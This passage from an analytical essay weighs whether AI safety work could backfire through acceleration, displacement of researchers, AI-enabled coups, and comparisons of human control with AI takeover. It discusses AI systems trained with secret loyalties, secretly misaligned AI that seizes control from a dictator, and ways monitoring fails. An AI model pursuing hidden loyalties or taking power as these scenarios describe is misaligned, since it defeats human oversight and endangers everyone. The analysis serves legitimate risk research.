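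METR's assessment provides even less evidence about the benefits. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic includes compute allocation among the indicators in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but the figures are its own. Even a reliable figure would measure how much compute the company devotes to safety without showing how much that work reduces the risk.

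The assessment also illustrates a drawback of openness. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the redacted information could speed up other developers. If that is right, publishing everything would have given the public a better safety assessment but also helped competitors build stronger models sooner.

### Displacement and attention

A safety project can do harm without speeding anything up, by taking people from better work. If a researcher would have lowered the risk by 0.02 percentage points in an old job and lowers it by only 0.01 in a new one, the new project looks successful but leaves the risk 0.01 points higher than it would have been. Founders rarely see this loss because they can't observe what their recruits would have done otherwise.

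Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many of them came because of its responsible practices. Some of them might otherwise have argued for caution at a more reckless company, or worked for a government or a university. Others might have left AI safety, in which case hiring them took little safety work away from other employers. A study of people who narrowly received or missed job offers could show how often each happens, but researchers would still have to estimate how much each career changes the risk of catastrophe.

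Advocacy can backfire because a warning that AI could become extraordinarily powerful may also make people want to build it. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, DiGiovanni discussed his suggestion that early campaigns about AI risk had looked robustly good to the people running them. The questioner replied that the danger was already known. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had coined the phrase "attention hazard" in 2011, and by 2015 at least one critic was saying that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, did more harm than good for this reason. DiGiovanni answered that people had known about such risks only in broad terms and so gave them too little weight.

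### A worked example

A simple illustrative model shows how much of this uncertainty a project can tolerate. Let s be the amount by which the work directly lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe. (This is not the s that stood for side effects in the earlier formula.) Let t be the number of months by which the work speeds up AI, and h the probability of catastrophe that each of those months adds. The change in risk is then

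−s + t · h

Suppose a research programme has s between 0.001 and 0.003, t between 0 and 0.5 months, and h between 0 and 0.01, and the representor allows every combination. These numbers suit a whole line of research like RLHF. A single grant would have a much smaller s and t, but dividing both by the same number would not change the sign.

| Case | s | t | h | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
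| Most favourable | 0.003 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.003 |
| All midpoints | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.005 | −0.00075 |
| Least favourable | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.01 | +0.004 |

Someone who used the midpoints as precise estimates would conclude that the programme lowers the risk, but the full ranges don't settle whether it does. If avoiding a catastrophe were good and nothing else mattered, the programme and the default would be incomparable under the full ranges.

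The programme breaks even when the risk added by acceleration, t · h, equals the reduction in risk from its safety work, s. It raises the risk overall when t · h is greater. If each month of acceleration adds 0.01 to the risk, the programme breaks even at three days of acceleration for the lowest s and nine days for the highest. A small speed-up can therefore be worth accepting for a large gain in safety, but under these assumptions it must be limited to days rather than months.

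Some AI safety researchers think that almost any part of their field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but still expect the field to reduce the risk substantially. Those beliefs are consistent, but to conclude that the work is robustly positive, someone with imprecise credences would also have to rule out every set of estimates on which the expected harm exceeds the expected gain.

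Better evidence about one quantity could be enough to show that the programme lowers the risk on every function. With the other ranges unchanged, this holds if s is always above 0.005, if t is always below 0.1 months, or if h is always below 0.002. Showing that the programme raises the risk on every function is harder, because either t or h could be zero, so both lower limits would have to rise. This asymmetry exists because the ranges were chosen on the assumption that the direct effect is beneficial.

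**Evidence about s.** Tests that don't simply track capability would help, as would evidence that companies use the method in the models they release. Turning such results into a probability of catastrophe is much harder. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how effectively safety research reduces the monthly chance of catastrophe. Evidence about displacement also matters, since s should be the gain over what the same people would otherwise have achieved.

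Historians of AI could gather evidence about t by looking at how soon independent groups reached the same technique, and investors' records might show how a product affected spending. The guess of one or two weeks for ChatGPT (0.25 to 0.5 months) falls within the example's range, but the higher investment figures would put t well above it. For an entire frontier company, t could be several months, and s would have to be correspondingly larger to compensate.

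**Evidence about h.** The value of h depends on the total risk and on how much a lost month of safety research matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which humans have a 75% chance of losing control during a full-speed takeoff, the period in which AI comes to surpass human scientists in every field. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) puts that period at 18 months. If the monthly risk were constant, it would be about 7.4%. Suppose losing one month of safety research raised the monthly risk by 3%, to about 7.6%. The total risk would rise from 75% to about 76%, which gives an h of 0.01. If the total risk were 10%, the lost month would have to raise the monthly risk by about 11% to add the same one percentage point to the total.

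The harm from losing a month of safety research also depends on when the month is lost. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to understand dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are far more informative. If he is right, a speed-up in 2022 that moved the whole schedule forward may have lost only a month of relatively unproductive research, whereas one that shortens the final stage would lose much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI may already let Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast. If safety researchers get a similar boost, a month now contains far more safety research than a month did in 2022.

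Even the assumption that h is never negative is open to challenge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes a danger that builds up each month a model of a given capability is in use. Moving faster shortens that exposure but leaves less time for research, so whether total risk rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

The example is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because it lets s and h vary independently. Both depend on how much safety research achieves. Someone who thinks that it achieves little should expect a small s, but should also expect little harm from losing a month of it. Suppose that acceleration does harm only by taking time away from safety research, and that the programme contributes as much safety as the whole field would produce in m months. Then s equals m · h, and the change in risk is

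h · (t − m)

As long as h is above zero, safety work lowers the risk if m is greater than t and raises it if m is less than t. For example, a programme that speeds up AI by two weeks lowers the risk if it adds more safety than the rest of the field would have produced in those two weeks. People can judge that without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. A major research programme with little commercial value could easily pass this test. A company at the frontier might add months to both m and t, so even someone who knew h exactly might not be able to tell whether it lowers or raises the risk.

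The simplification leaves out complacency, the time that legislators and regulators, as well as researchers, lose to acceleration, and any effect on who holds power or on the chance of war.

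## Could AI safety work shift power or provoke conflict?

AI safety work could prevent every AI takeover and still leave the world with a tyrant who rules through obedient AI systems. It might make that outcome more likely, because AI that reliably follows its operators' instructions will follow malicious ones too. Rules that confine advanced AI to a few companies or governments could add to their power, and efforts to keep one country ahead could provoke its rivals. In each case, the work would achieve its aim but cause harm elsewhere, which threatens implementation robustness.

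### AI systems in place of supporters

Rulers need other people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out policies and workers have to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the main report on this danger, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove that check. They have in mind systems that surpass top human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, along with robots that can replace soldiers. They describe three mechanisms:

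- *Singular loyalty.* A leader openly insists that AI systems in the army or civil service obey that leader personally. A president might argue that military robots should answer to the commander-in-chief, and use a crisis to rush them into service.
- *Secret loyalty.* The head of an AI company has its systems covertly trained to serve that one person. Each generation of AI helps to design the next and passes the loyalty on, until it reaches the systems that armed forces use.
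- *Exclusive access.* A few executives or officials have far stronger AI than anyone else. They use it to hack military systems, build weapons in secret or outmanoeuvre their political opponents.

Coup plotters wouldn't need the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. In episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson explains this using Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that plotters win by convincing the rest of the military that they have already won. If a tenth of an automated army obeyed the plotters and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the coup could succeed.

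Filan pointed out that a loyal robot army would depend on alignment, which is what safety researchers hope to achieve. Davidson replied that a coup requires only that the plotters believe alignment has succeeded. What happens next depends on whether the AI systems are actually aligned.

| AI systems | Would-be dictator's likely choice | Who ends up in control |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be misaligned | Does not rely on them | No change |
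| Secretly misaligned | Stages the coup | The dictator for a while, then the AI systems |
| Aligned with the dictator | Stages the coup | The dictator |

Davidson concludes that solving alignment adds to the risk of a coup mainly if people would otherwise have known that it was unsolved. The table also suggests that the risk depends on the kind of safety work. If someone wants to become a dictator, fixing hidden misalignment would replace an AI takeover with a human tyranny, while exposing it would give that person a reason to hold back, at least until somebody used the results to fix it. Tests for deception therefore look safer in this respect than training methods that make models more obedient.

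### How likely, and how bad?

Davidson puts the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years at roughly 10%. He gave this figure to Gus Docker on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in an interview that The Cognitive Revolution reposted as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He would put the risk at around 2% based on existing political trends alone, ignoring AI. On AXRP he again said 10%, called the number "very made up", and gave about the same figure for an AI takeover. He reasoned loosely there from two doubtful steps with a probability of about 40% each, which multiply to 16%, and then wondered whether the total should be higher because either company heads or heads of state could carry out a coup.

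These are one researcher's guesses about how likely a coup is, but whether safety work does more good than harm depends on how much it changes that probability. If the risk would be 10% with or without the work, it is no argument against doing the work. A coup in one country is also different from permanent rule by a malevolent person. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, argues that concentrated power isn't enough to show that a catastrophe will follow. Someone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail.

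The character of the people who seize power is part of that explanation. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution reposted, Davidson said that rule by ten people would be bad but better than rule by one, because ten people bring more moral views and have to compromise. He also expects a contest for sole power to select more strongly for psychopaths. He cares less about which moral theory a single ruler holds than about whether that ruler lets other outlooks flourish. These claims are plausible but rest on judgement, not measurement, and they allow for regimes ranging from tolerable to appalling. A reasonable representor should cover that range.

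### Confining advanced AI to a few hands

There are good safety reasons to restrict access to models that can design weapons or break into computer networks, but restrictions give those who keep access an advantage over everyone else. A rule meant to keep AI away from terrorists could therefore create the exclusive access that a coup requires. Forethought expects companies to withhold their most dangerous capabilities from the public, and perhaps from most of their own employees. A chief executive might still demand unrestricted access, citing productivity, and a head of state might do so citing national security.

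A single national AI project would take confinement furthest. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give several reasons to fear one. No outside group would understand the technology well enough to check the project's systems for secret loyalties, and no comparable AI would exist to monitor them. Without competitors for customers, the project would have less reason to share what it had built. Any hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect the entire government and army at once. But a single project might also reduce racing between companies, invest more in safety and protect its models better against theft. They advise avoiding centralisation unless other risks make it necessary.

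Davidson thinks a national AI project is the one case where measures against coups and measures against AI takeover may seriously conflict, though he doesn't think the conflict is inevitable. He told AXRP that a national project designed with coups in mind could lower the risk of a coup below today's level, because so little constrains either the companies or the president. He would still prefer several regulated projects.

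Opening everything to the public would replace one danger with another. Forethought recommends something in between, which depends on the capability:

| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Political and strategic advice | The public where possible, otherwise many bodies, including all political parties |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, under monitoring |
| Weapons design | Few users, with several branches of government overseeing them |
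| AI research | Employees and auditors, so that no one can hide a loyalty from them |

The risk of a coup depends more on how many independent parties have access than on whether access is restricted. A licensing law might raise the risk very little if it left three companies at the frontier and opened their models to outside auditors, but it could raise the risk a lot if it left only one company or kept the auditors out. Davidson thinks even two separate companies would provide much of the protection. Each could audit the other's models for hidden loyalties, and an army could let one company's AI shut down a robot that the other's AI controlled.

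### Helping one country to lead

Someone who fears reckless AI development might want a careful country to build advanced AI first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a version of this plan, in which a coalition of US-aligned democracies stays ahead and uses its position to press other states into a non-proliferation regime. But the paper also observes that a state with superintelligent AI could forcibly stop other states' AI programmes. A rival government that expects this has reasons to speed up its own programme, steal or sabotage the leader's models, or attack before the lead becomes decisive.

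Automated armies would make some of these options more tempting. Most weapons can only destroy an enemy's forces, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack could let the attacker take over an AI-controlled army.

Rivalry between states and coups within them can also make each other worse. Fear of war encourages armies to deploy AI before anyone has tested its safeguards, and Forethought thinks this is one way singularly loyal systems could enter service. A country that then fell to a coup might become more aggressive. Davidson argued on AXRP that the United States would probably not use a lead in AI to dominate other countries while power at home remained divided, partly because many of its factions value trade and allies and its companies would compete to sell AI abroad. A dictator could overrule the factions and force the companies to charge foreigners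 extortionate prices. A democracy that won the AI race might therefore stop being the kind of country its supporters wanted to win.

Suppose that helping one country lead in AI lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points but raises the probability of a great-power war by 1 point. If one in ten of these wars led to something as bad as an AI catastrophe, the war risk would cancel half of the gain. If three in ten did, the strategy would do more harm than good. Nobody has fought a war with these weapons, so it is hard to rule out either figure.

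This objection applies to a particular strategy, not to AI safety work in general. A safety method that every country can use gives none of them a lead. Agreements that let rivals inspect one another's AI projects could reduce the fear that drives a race, though a government that tried to impose one by threats would again risk provoking conflict.

### The ten-to-one case

To compare these harms with the benefit of avoiding an AI takeover, DiGiovanni distinguishes futures by whose values get locked in before civilisation spreads into space. These values could belong to AI systems that have disempowered humans, to relatively benevolent humans, or to relatively malevolent ones. In DiGiovanni's toy case, an intervention moves 10 percentage points of probability from AI takeover to benevolent human control, and 1 point from AI takeover to malevolent human control.

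Let B be the value of benevolent control, R the value of rule by AI systems and M the value of malevolent control. The intervention gains B − R with a probability of 0.10 and loses R − M with a probability of 0.01, so it changes expected value by

0.10 · (B − R) − 0.01 · (R − M)

This is negative when 0.01 · (R − M) is greater than 0.10 · (B − R). Multiplying both sides by 100 gives the condition for harm:

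R − M > 10 · (B − R)

The intervention is harmful exactly when the loss from replacing AI takeover with malevolent control is more than ten times the gain from replacing it with benevolent control. The first row below uses DiGiovanni's numbers, and the others are further illustrations.

| Valuation | B | R | M | Expected gain | Expected loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover nearly as good as benevolent control | 70 | 65 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
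| AI takeover much worse than benevolent control | 70 | 40 | 0 | 3 | 0.4 | +2.6 |
| AI takeover worth nothing, tyranny horrific | 70 | 0 | −800 | 7 | 8 | −1 |

Every row ranks the futures in the same order and uses the same probabilities. Outcome robustness holds, because benevolent human control is always better than AI takeover. Yet someone whose representor includes both of the first two valuations can't say whether the intervention is better than the default, because it also shifts a small amount of probability to malevolent control.

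However, the result is negative only with fairly extreme values. If malevolent control scores 0 and benevolent control scores 100, the intervention does harm only if AI takeover scores above about 91. AI takeover could score that high because an AI-run future would be almost as good as a benevolent human one, which is a separate dispute, or because malevolent control would be so much worse than both that the difference between them is small by comparison. If malevolent control were no worse than AI takeover, the intervention couldn't do harm.

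The ratio of ten to one is also an assumption. It means that one in 11 of the rescued futures, or about 9%, ends in malevolent control. That is close to Davidson's 10% for an American coup, but only by coincidence, because his figure includes coups whose leaders are neither malevolent nor permanent. At a less favourable ratio of three to one, AI takeover would only have to score above 75 for preventing it to do harm.

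Some policies could directly shift probability from benevolent to malevolent control, a harm the toy case leaves out. A badly designed national project might do this in futures where no AI system would ever have tried to take over. With the middle row's values, each percentage point shifted this way subtracts 0.7, so a little under 4 points would cancel the gain of 2.6. For a policy that concentrates power, this harm may well be the larger worry.

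### Safeguards that also bind the operators

Much of the work that guards against misaligned AI would also make a coup harder. Davidson's examples include transparency, model evaluations, whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing resources. A system that monitors an AI agent for unauthorised behaviour can also record an official's illegal instructions to it. In the episode reposted by The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson suggested to Docker that AI companies could write such monitoring into government contracts as an ordinary safety measure, which officials would find hard to refuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that alignment need not, in principle, increase misuse, and recommends robustness, AI control methods and, above all, good governance.

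Safeguards against rogue AI only partly protect against misuse of AI by a company's own leaders. A search for AI systems running without permission won't catch a chief executive misusing authorized ones, and monitoring won't restrain leaders if they alone receive the alerts. Forethought therefore asks for security that binds even senior executives, separate teams for different stages of training, and auditors who can see the training data and code. Companies that have already paid for protection against rogue AI may not want to pay for these as well. A safety project should count as reducing the risk from leaders only if its results go to someone the operator can't dismiss.

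Alignment can also produce AI that refuses orders. Building a robot army that rejects an order to dissolve the legislature would take much the same technical skill as building one that obeys the president. Davidson thinks that AI systems built to follow the law and preserve a balance of power could eventually make coups rarer than they are now. On this view, the danger is concentrated in a transition period, and good alignment helps to end it.

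Filan objected that laws are often unclear, and that the United States exists because some people broke the law. AI that enforced today's rules too strictly might prevent changes that later generations would welcome. Davidson accepted that a naive version could lock in too much. A more immediate difficulty is that somebody has to choose between an army that obeys and one that refuses. Davidson isn't confident that current American law would forbid the obedient army, and a president who wanted one would have considerable power to get it.

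Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. They answer that removing an established safeguard is difficult, that other powerful people would resist, and that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity. These are good reasons to expect safeguards to lower the risk of a power grab, but they don't rule out every credence function on which a particular project raises it, especially if the project makes AI obedient now and leaves the safeguards to somebody else.

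### Would a tyranny be easier to undo?

Human tyrannies have usually ended, because dictators die, their allies desert them or their subjects revolt. AI systems that had taken control might never give it up. If human tyranny is easier to reverse than AI takeover, safety work could still be good on balance even if it led to some tyranny.

The toy case shows how much difference this makes. Take the values on which the intervention came out harmful, with 70 for benevolent control, 65 for AI takeover and 0 for malevolent control. Suppose that a fraction f of malevolent regimes eventually give way to benevolent control, and ignore what people suffer in the meantime, which is small beside the whole of the future. A malevolent regime is then worth 70f on average, and the intervention does harm only if

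65 − 70f > 50

or f is below about 0.21. If the chance of recovery is better than roughly one in five, the verdict changes from harmful to beneficial.

Past tyrannies are a poor guide to whether an AI-enabled one would fall, because they fell for reasons that AI could remove. Once machines can do every job, a dictator no longer has to share power with military commanders or fear a general strike. Forethought warns that coup leaders might stay in power indefinitely, using AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. But a regime that uses AI for surveillance and still relies on human soldiers could fall as earlier ones did. So could a regime in a weaker country, if stronger countries remained free and were willing to intervene.

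The quality of alignment also affects how long a tyranny could last. A dictator could trust well-aligned AI to defend the regime for as long as it ran, whereas secretly misaligned AI would eventually take power from the dictator. The calculation should therefore use the chance of recovery from a tyranny equipped with reliable AI, which is likely to be lower than the chance for tyrannies in general.

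## Is human survival and control better than what would replace it?

The ten-to-one case assumed that benevolent human control would be better than AI takeover, and outcome robustness depends on that comparison. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave this region of space empty, but an AI system that killed everyone might go on to settle it. Unlike deflecting the asteroid, preventing the AI catastrophe would then replace a future in which AI settles space with one in which humans do. Someone who expects human settlement of space to cause more suffering than happiness might therefore still prefer it to an AI future that would cause even more suffering.

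This distinction caused confusion in *Discussion Thread*, an online debate from March 2025. The organisers asked whether people should work on reducing the chance of "our" extinction or on improving the futures in which "we" survive, and they defined "we" as intelligent life that originates on Earth. On that definition, an AI system could kill every human without causing extinction, as long as it survived. One participant ignored the definition because it was so far from ordinary usage. An organiser then suggested counting AI systems as survivors only if they were conscious or morally valuable. Another participant objected that people who disagree about what is valuable would then disagree about what counts as extinction.

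It is similarly unclear what counts as "human". In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) imagines a future with no biological humans but billions of minds running on computers, all derived from scans of human brains. Many people would hesitate to call that extinction. On one view he describes, the values that govern the future matter, whatever kind of body their holders have. Human values are flawed, but the alternatives are the indifference of nature or the values of some successor species, and neither inspires much confidence.

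### Will future agents want what we value?

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend human survival in detail. They add up welfare across all beings and assume that nearly all expected lives lie in futures where humans or their descendants settle space.

They start by imagining today's world spread across other planets, with its people, farms and wildlife. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals probably have bad lives, and most wild animals are small creatures that die young. In their model, this future is good overall if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. Nobody knows how to choose between these rules, and they give very different weights to small animals. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human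 would count for a millionth as much as a human under the first rule, but a thousandth as much under the second.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on an argument about preferences. Future agents will have powerful tools, so the fate of everyone else will depend on what those agents want for others. Their wishes could relate in three ways to the wishes we would have after ideal reflection:

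- *Parallel:* they want what we would want.
- *Orthogonal:* they care about things that are neutral to us, and are indifferent to what we value.
- *Anti-parallel:* they value exactly what we would regard as bad.

Anti-parallel preferences are unlikely because there are vastly more ways to differ from a set of values than to be its exact opposite. The standard example of a misaligned AI system is one whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a system has no aversion to happy lives, just as people have no aversion to paperclips. Agents who reflect on their values also have some tendency to end up with parallel ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect future agents to devote far more resources to deliberately creating good lives than to deliberately creating bad ones. They think this difference could outweigh a great deal of accidental harm, because minds designed for happiness would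 experience much more happiness than minds designed for work.

Accidental harm is still the main danger. Factory farming exists because people want cheap meat, not because they hate animals. Agents with orthogonal preferences might similarly create huge numbers of conscious digital workers and not care how they felt. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that even a little concern for the workers would prevent much of this suffering, since agents could probably avoid most of it without losing much productivity.

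They conclude that settlement by humans or their descendants is good on most welfare-focused views, though not an overwhelming majority. They also call work against extinction "robustly positive", meaning that it looks good from many moral perspectives. This is a weaker claim than being positive on every function in a representor. They restrict the conclusion to causes of extinction other than AI. One of their reasons is that the same work prevents smaller disasters, after which civilisation might recover with worse values. This reason adds little support in the case of AI, because they expect a misaligned system to be more likely to kill everyone.

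The argument about preferences does apply to AI, and it favours human control. If a misaligned AI system has orthogonal preferences, it will use almost none of its resources to make lives go well, whereas humans will probably use some of theirs. But this doesn't settle which of the two would cause more accidental harm.

### Doubts about the optimistic case

Some critics share Brauner and Grosse-Holz's concern for the far future but think they expect too much from reflection. Evolution favours creatures that regard life as worth living however much they suffer, and cultures that discourage reproduction tend to disappear. If future people agree with us that spreading life is good, it might therefore be because they have inherited the same bias we have. Competition may also favour the values that spread best, whether or not they are kind.

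History gives these critics some support. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent any large new source of human-caused suffering would have missed the growth of factory farming. Digital minds are even stranger to us than animals are, so people may be slower to care about them. The scale of space settlement also makes unlikely mistakes important. A one-in-a-million chance that humans spread wildlife to a million Earth-sized planets adds as much expected wildlife as Earth has now.

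Another objection is that good futures may be harder to produce than bad ones. Many people think a very valuable future needs the right combination of happiness, freedom, knowledge, relationships and other goods, whereas intense pain is bad by itself. Suppose that one human-controlled future in 20 has the right combination and is worth 100, and that suffering caused by carelessness makes each of the others worth −2. The average value is then 3.1, but it would be −0.7 if each of the others were worth −6.

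In *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, the contributors had agreed to argue against the value of survival, but one ended up defending it. This contributor thought that the extreme outcomes settle the question, and found it much easier to imagine an AI system that deliberately maximises value than one that deliberately maximises suffering. The argument is persuasive about deliberate effects, but it relies on somebody eventually directing powerful AI towards good ends. The same contributor worried that humans might be more likely than the average species to build misaligned AI.

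Even with the pessimistic numbers, however, human control could be better or worse than AI takeover. If an AI system would always produce the careless suffering and never the ideal outcome, its future would be worth −6, much worse than human control at −0.7. If the AI system had little use for minds that can suffer, and its future were worth −0.5, human control would be slightly worse.

### A universe that doesn't stay empty

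Brauner and Grosse-Holz build this kind of comparison into a formula. Let V_h be the amount of good in a future that humans settle and D_h the amount of bad. Let V_n and D_n be the same amounts for a civilisation that replaces them, and p the probability that such a civilisation arises if humans die out. Human survival is then worth

(V_h − D_h) − p · (V_n − D_n)

They expect a replacement to have a worse ratio of good to bad, because what we would value on reflection probably depends partly on human culture and human brains. They also expect it to contain less that matters to us, good or bad. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, giving the replacement half the human ratio of good to bad and half the human total of good plus bad.

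| Good and bad in the human future | Nothing replaces humans | Replacement half the time | Replacement certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist: 3 good, 1 bad | +2 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| Mild pessimist: 1.9 good, 2.1 bad | −0.2 | +0.18 | +0.55 |
| Strong pessimist: 1 good, 3 bad | −2 | −1.29 | −0.57 |

The prospect of a replacement makes survival slightly less valuable to this optimist, but it changes the mild pessimist's verdict on survival from bad to good. The strong pessimist still considers survival bad, because this replacement contains less of everything, including suffering. The last column is closest to an AI takeover, in which the replacement already exists and has every opportunity to spread.

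For any pessimist, survival is good only if the replacement would be more than 1/p times as bad as the human future, where p is the probability that a replacement appears. This condition is hard to meet for a new intelligent species on Earth, which would need millions of years to evolve and would reach less of space. It is much easier to meet for an AI system that has just taken over, since p is close to 1 and the system need only be slightly worse than humans. But at least one critic tentatively thinks that a misaligned AI system would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Some readers of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's draft also doubted that their own values, after reflection, would depend on anything specifically human. These doubts are enough to leave some pessimists unsure whether human survival and control is good or bad.

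Humans might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that there is a 20% chance that we would, on reflection, find the universe already full of things we care about, and they suppose that a quarter of altruistic resources would then go to reducing what is bad. They also guess that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on anti-altruistic ones. On these figures, agents would in expectation use about 5% of the combined resources to relieve suffering and 2.5% to create it. One critic thinks 10 to 1 is the most anyone should assume, which changes the shares to 4.5% and 10%. The two shares are equal at a ratio of about 20 to 1, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether the true ratio is higher or lower.

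### If aliens arrive later

Alien civilisations might eventually settle the space that humans left empty. *Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources* gives 84% as its main estimate of the share they would recover, while *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* suggests roughly 30% to 95%. The 84% figure depends on a disputed approach to decision theory, which says people should treat the choices of their exact copies elsewhere in the universe as under their own control.

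Riché's *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming* multiplies the 84% by a speculative guess that aliens would create about 90% as much value as humans from the same resources, which gives about 75%. Preventing an extinction that left space to aliens would then have only about a quarter of the value it would have in an otherwise empty universe. If aliens would recover only 30% of the resources, preventing extinction would keep 73% of that value.

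The possibility of aliens usually strengthens the case for safety work to prevent AI takeover. A misaligned AI system would take resources that aliens might have used well. A reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* adds that such a system could spread at close to the speed of light and destroy every civilisation it met. Humans might also conquer or exterminate aliens, so the argument depends on humans treating them better than the AI would.

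Some AI safety work could nevertheless become harmful. Suppose an early AI system would kill everyone and then break down, leaving space to aliens. A project that stops it saves humanity for the moment, but a later, more capable system might take over and spread. In the more optimistic of Riché's two scenarios, an aligned civilisation is worth 1, a misaligned one 0, and leaving space to aliens 0.5. If four of every ten futures the project rescues end in an aligned civilisation and six in a misaligned one, the ten are worth 4 in total, whereas leaving space to aliens in all ten would have been worth 5.

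In Riché's model, the value of leaving space to aliens is always 75% of the average value of a civilisation from Earth. Rescuing a future therefore does harm only if that future is less than 75% as likely as the average future to end in alignment. That could easily be true of a world that has just come close to destruction. Riché calls the possible change from benefit to harm speculative and suggests that it could affect work on controlling misaligned AI systems and preventing misuse. This possibility is no reason to doubt work that makes alignment more likely.

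### Complete ignorance about the future's value

Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, asks what happens to the case for reducing extinction risk if nobody can tell whether the far future will be good or bad. He points out that the usual estimates assume people will have good lives, on average, for between 100 million and 10 billion years. But Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts declined towards chance within five years, and scientists rarely project population or climate much more than a century ahead. Kruus also cites Karl Popper's argument that history depends on new knowledge, which nobody can predict without already having it.

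Kruus finds it plausible that we are completely ignorant, though he doesn't insist on it. If we are, he thinks we should consider every good future exactly as likely as an equally bad one. The expected value of the far future is then zero, which leaves only the benefit to people alive today.

He applies this to a model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the risk that a biological catastrophe causes human extinction. In the model, $250 billion spent on healthcare systems reduces the risk this century by 1% of its initial level. The cost of saving a year of life is

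C / (N · L · R)

where C is the $250 billion, N is the expected number of such catastrophes in a century, L is the number of life-years that one would destroy, and R is the 1% reduction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give six estimates of the result, because they calculate N in three ways with an upper and a lower bound for each. Kruus changes L and compares the results with the $100 per life-year that he takes as the cost of the best global health charities.

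| Belief about the far future | Life-years at stake (L) | Estimates on which the work beats the charities |
|---|---|---|
| Every life is good | 10¹⁶ | 5 of 6 |
| Good and bad futures are equally likely | 4 × 10¹¹ | 1 of 6 |
| 50.1% chance that it is good overall | About 10¹³ | 4 of 6 |

The middle row counts only the eight billion people alive today and assumes each has 50 years left. Preventing extinction is then still good but usually less cost-effective than the charities. In the last row, a slightly better than even chance of a good future is enough to restore the original verdict. If possible futures range evenly from entirely good to entirely bad, raising the probability of a good one from 50% to 50.1% adds about 25 times as many expected life-years as everyone alive today has left. Kruus notes that a smaller future population would require a much higher probability.

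So ignorance has this effect only if it is almost perfectly balanced, and being unable to predict events doesn't show that it is. Someone who knows nothing about politics in the year one million can still accept Brauner and Grosse-Holz's reason for thinking that agents aim at good outcomes more often than bad ones. Even a very weak reason of this kind would change the probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

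Imprecise credences make the same sensitivity a problem for the defender. Suppose someone's probability that the future is good overall ranges from 49% to 51%. In the last row's model, the expected value of the far future then ranges from −10¹⁴ to 10¹⁴ life-years, and the 4 × 10¹¹ life-years of people alive today are too few to determine whether the total is positive. Preventing extinction would be robustly positive only if every probability function in the person's set gave a good future a probability above about 49.996%. With a precise probability of 50%, preventing extinction would be less valuable but still positive, whereas this range makes it incomparable with doing nothing.

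Kruus's model concerns biological risk, and he accepts that the case for preventing an AI lock-in is fairly resistant to his argument, because a long-lasting civilisation would exist with or without the lock-in. He adds that if the human future has zero expected value, preventing an AI takeover has astronomical value only if the takeover would cause astronomical suffering. And anyone so uncertain that they treat good and bad human futures as cancelling out would probably have to treat AI futures the same way, which leaves no clear difference in value between the two.

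### Views that give suffering more weight

Suffering-focused ethics covers a family of views on which preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. One argument for it starts from the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which ordinary utilitarians must accept. If happiness and suffering simply add up, a world with a vast number of tormented people is better than one where everyone is extremely happy, as long as it also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* includes another argument, based on personal choice, that many people would refuse a week of the worst possible torture no matter how much happiness they were offered in return.

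People with these views worry especially about s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Settling space makes such suffering possible, so they may see little reason to deflect an asteroid that would wipe out humanity. AI takeover is different because a misaligned system would probably settle space too, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out. They quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who thinks most work against extinction is unpromising from a suffering-focused perspective but makes an exception for AI alignment.

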